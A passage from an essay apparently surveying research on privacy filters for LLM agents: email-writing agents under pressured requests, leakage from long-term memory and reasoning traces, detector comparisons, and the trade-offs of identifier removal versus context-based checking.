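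Unlike the study by Guo and colleagues, *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) compares defences, using 149 email tasks. The baseline is a loop in which PrivacyChecker examines each draft and returns it to the main model if it fails. The alternative adds a small local model that edits the draft before the check, following a written "contract" that specifies what to keep, what to make vaguer and what not to add. For the teacher's leave request, the contract might tell the model to keep the dates, change "chemotherapy" to "personal reasons" and not invent a family wedding. If the email still fails the check after the permitted number of repairs, the system blocks it.

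With ordinary requests, 17 of the 149 tasks leaked something under the baseline and 6 under the combined system. The number of usable emails rose from 127 to 138. When requests pressed for exact values, raw records or supporting evidence, 42 tasks leaked under the baseline, 32 with local editing alone and 28 under the combined system. A model from the same family as the checker counted the leaks, so it may have missed some of the same leaks.

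Long-term memory gives an agent more information to leak. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants usually load a fixed set of stored facts into every conversation. A note about the teacher's cancer treatment could therefore be in the model's context while it drafts a dinner invitation. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for indirect clues in such messages. An invitation that avoids the word "cancer" but proposes a date "between treatments" would reveal almost as much. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines risks that arise only when an agent draws on several sessions.

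Identifier filters can also hide sensitive text from a cloud provider. *DP-MemView* (2026) describes MemPrivacy, a system that replaces sensitive spans in memories with typed placeholders before the memories go to the cloud, then restores the spans on the user's side. But MemPrivacy doesn't determine whether a restored fact belongs in an email.

### Personal data in reasoning traces

A model that reasons about a secret may repeat it in its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models produce before the answer. Operators may log this trace even when users never see it.

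Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, gave six models 11 types of invented personal details under a policy against repeating them. They then asked for the details, either directly or with a request to think step by step. The average leakage rate was 52.3% with direct requests and 86.3% with step-by-step prompting. Llama 3.3 repeated Social Security numbers in 4% of the direct tests and all of the step-by-step ones.

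The experiment shows that an instruction not to repeat something gives little protection. It doesn't show how often a trace repeats a detail that nobody requested, because the prompts were direct requests for the data. The step-by-step prompt also required a final answer in a fixed format, which may account for some of the increase.

Ahrend and colleagues ran several detectors on the same outputs. Their weighted F1 counts a card or Social Security number nine times as heavily as a name or job title.

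| Detector | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GLiNER2, a small named-entity model | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Opus found the most, but its weighted score ranged from 0.998 on Llama's output to 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. GLiNER2, a specialised detector with 205 million parameters, never scored below 0.619, which made it the steadier choice for the most dangerous identifiers. None of the 11 types covers health, so the comparison doesn't show which detector would detect the teacher's treatment in a trace.

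### Objections and replies

A filter that judges context has to read the text it protects, as does an identifier detector. If either runs on another company's server, the user discloses the message before any filtering happens. CAPID and GRASP avoid this by running locally. The email system of Cai and colleagues solves only part of the problem, because its editing model is local but its main model and checker are remote and receive the private material.

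The context may also be incomplete or false. A checker that sees one email can't detect that last week's email supplied the other half of a secret, or that the "school nurse" asking about the teacher's absence is really a colleague. In Cai and colleagues' test, leaks rose sharply under pressure, which shows how much the wording of a request can matter. A partial fix is to take facts such as the recipient's role from a staff directory instead of the message, and to block the email when those facts are missing. Pattern rules have an advantage here because the reason given in a request doesn't affect whether they block a card number.

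Somebody must also choose the norms. For *AgentCIScope*, a language model played three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept a restriction only if all three agreed. They also checked it against a law or policy. This method gives defensible labels but leaves out the contested cases, and the 85 people who redacted documents for Brynjólfsson and colleagues disagreed about many of those. A user's own words can settle some of them. Text A includes the norm that the head must not know yet, and a model can follow it without deciding what schools owe their staff.

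Ganesh and colleagues doubt that one tool can adapt to every setting and stay easy to use, because adapting it requires users to understand their own privacy needs. They also argue that an imperfect general filter is not necessarily better than none, because it can make people feel safe enough to share things they would otherwise have kept back. This objection applies to both identifier filters and context filters, and perhaps more to context filters, since a promise to understand context is more reassuring than a promise to remove phone numbers.

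Auditors can read a list of rules and get the same result each time they run it, but a model's decisions vary between runs. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that follows plain-language rules and records, for each redaction, the rule it applied and a reason. This record makes mistakes easier to review, although a plausible reason may not be the real cause of the decision. It also doesn't explain why the model missed a sensitive passage.

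The most practical objections are cost and speed. Staab and colleagues put each round of rewriting with GPT-4 at under 3.5 cents per comment, so three rounds on the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected could cost up to about $130,000. Prices have fallen a great deal since, and GRASP's base model costs roughly 1% as much to run as GPT-4o. But a full round of rewriting and self-checking with GRASP takes 13.8 seconds per comment, which is acceptable for one sensitive post but far too slow for a training corpus of trillions of tokens. Adding an inexpensive local editing step can reduce spending on remote models. In Cai and colleagues' system, local editing reduced the use of remote models by 18% for ordinary requests and 37% under pressure.

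### Identifier removal as a first layer

CAPID's data give a good reason to remove identifiers first. The annotators judged health details necessary to the question 56% of the time and occupations 52%, but names only 1% and codes such as account numbers never. A high-recall filter for names and numbers would therefore rarely make a chatbot's answer worse, and it can run on a laptop before any text leaves the user's control. Ganesh and colleagues think this kind of filtering may be enough for someone who wants help with the grammar of casual emails.

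However, if the first filter replaces both the head teacher and the doctor with [PERSON], a context filter can no longer determine which of them should hear about the chemotherapy. Replacing each name with the same fake name throughout, or with a label such as [HEAD TEACHER], would preserve the roles. The system must also store a table of replacements securely so that it can restore the real names before sending an email. High recall has little downside only if the filter leaves ordinary words alone, and the thirteen combined detectors that Maier and colleagues tested on the Enron emails did not.

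Few experiments compare the two approaches on the same data:

| Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azure and repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues; Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh) | Facts a model can infer, and usefulness | Rewriting hides far more; usefulness varies with the test |
| Presidio and CAPID (Ponomarenko and colleagues) | Personal details found | CAPID finds more, under its own labels |
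| Rules, GLiNER2 and model judges (Ahrend and colleagues) | Identifiers caught in outputs | GLiNER2 is best by risk, Opus by recall |
| Checker loop with and without local editing (Cai and colleagues) | Leaks, usable emails and cost | Using both leaks least |

Microsoft compared its reasoning prompt and its training on the same models and tasks, but it tested PrivacyChecker on different models, so its figures don't show how PrivacyChecker compares with the other two. None of the agent experiments here includes an identifier filter, alone or in front of a context checker. Cai and colleagues' 149 tasks would suit such a test because they already have labelled secrets and a measure of whether the email is still usable. If the identifier filter stopped most of the card and account numbers with very little computation, the context checker, which needs more, would have to catch only the details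 that no pattern describes.
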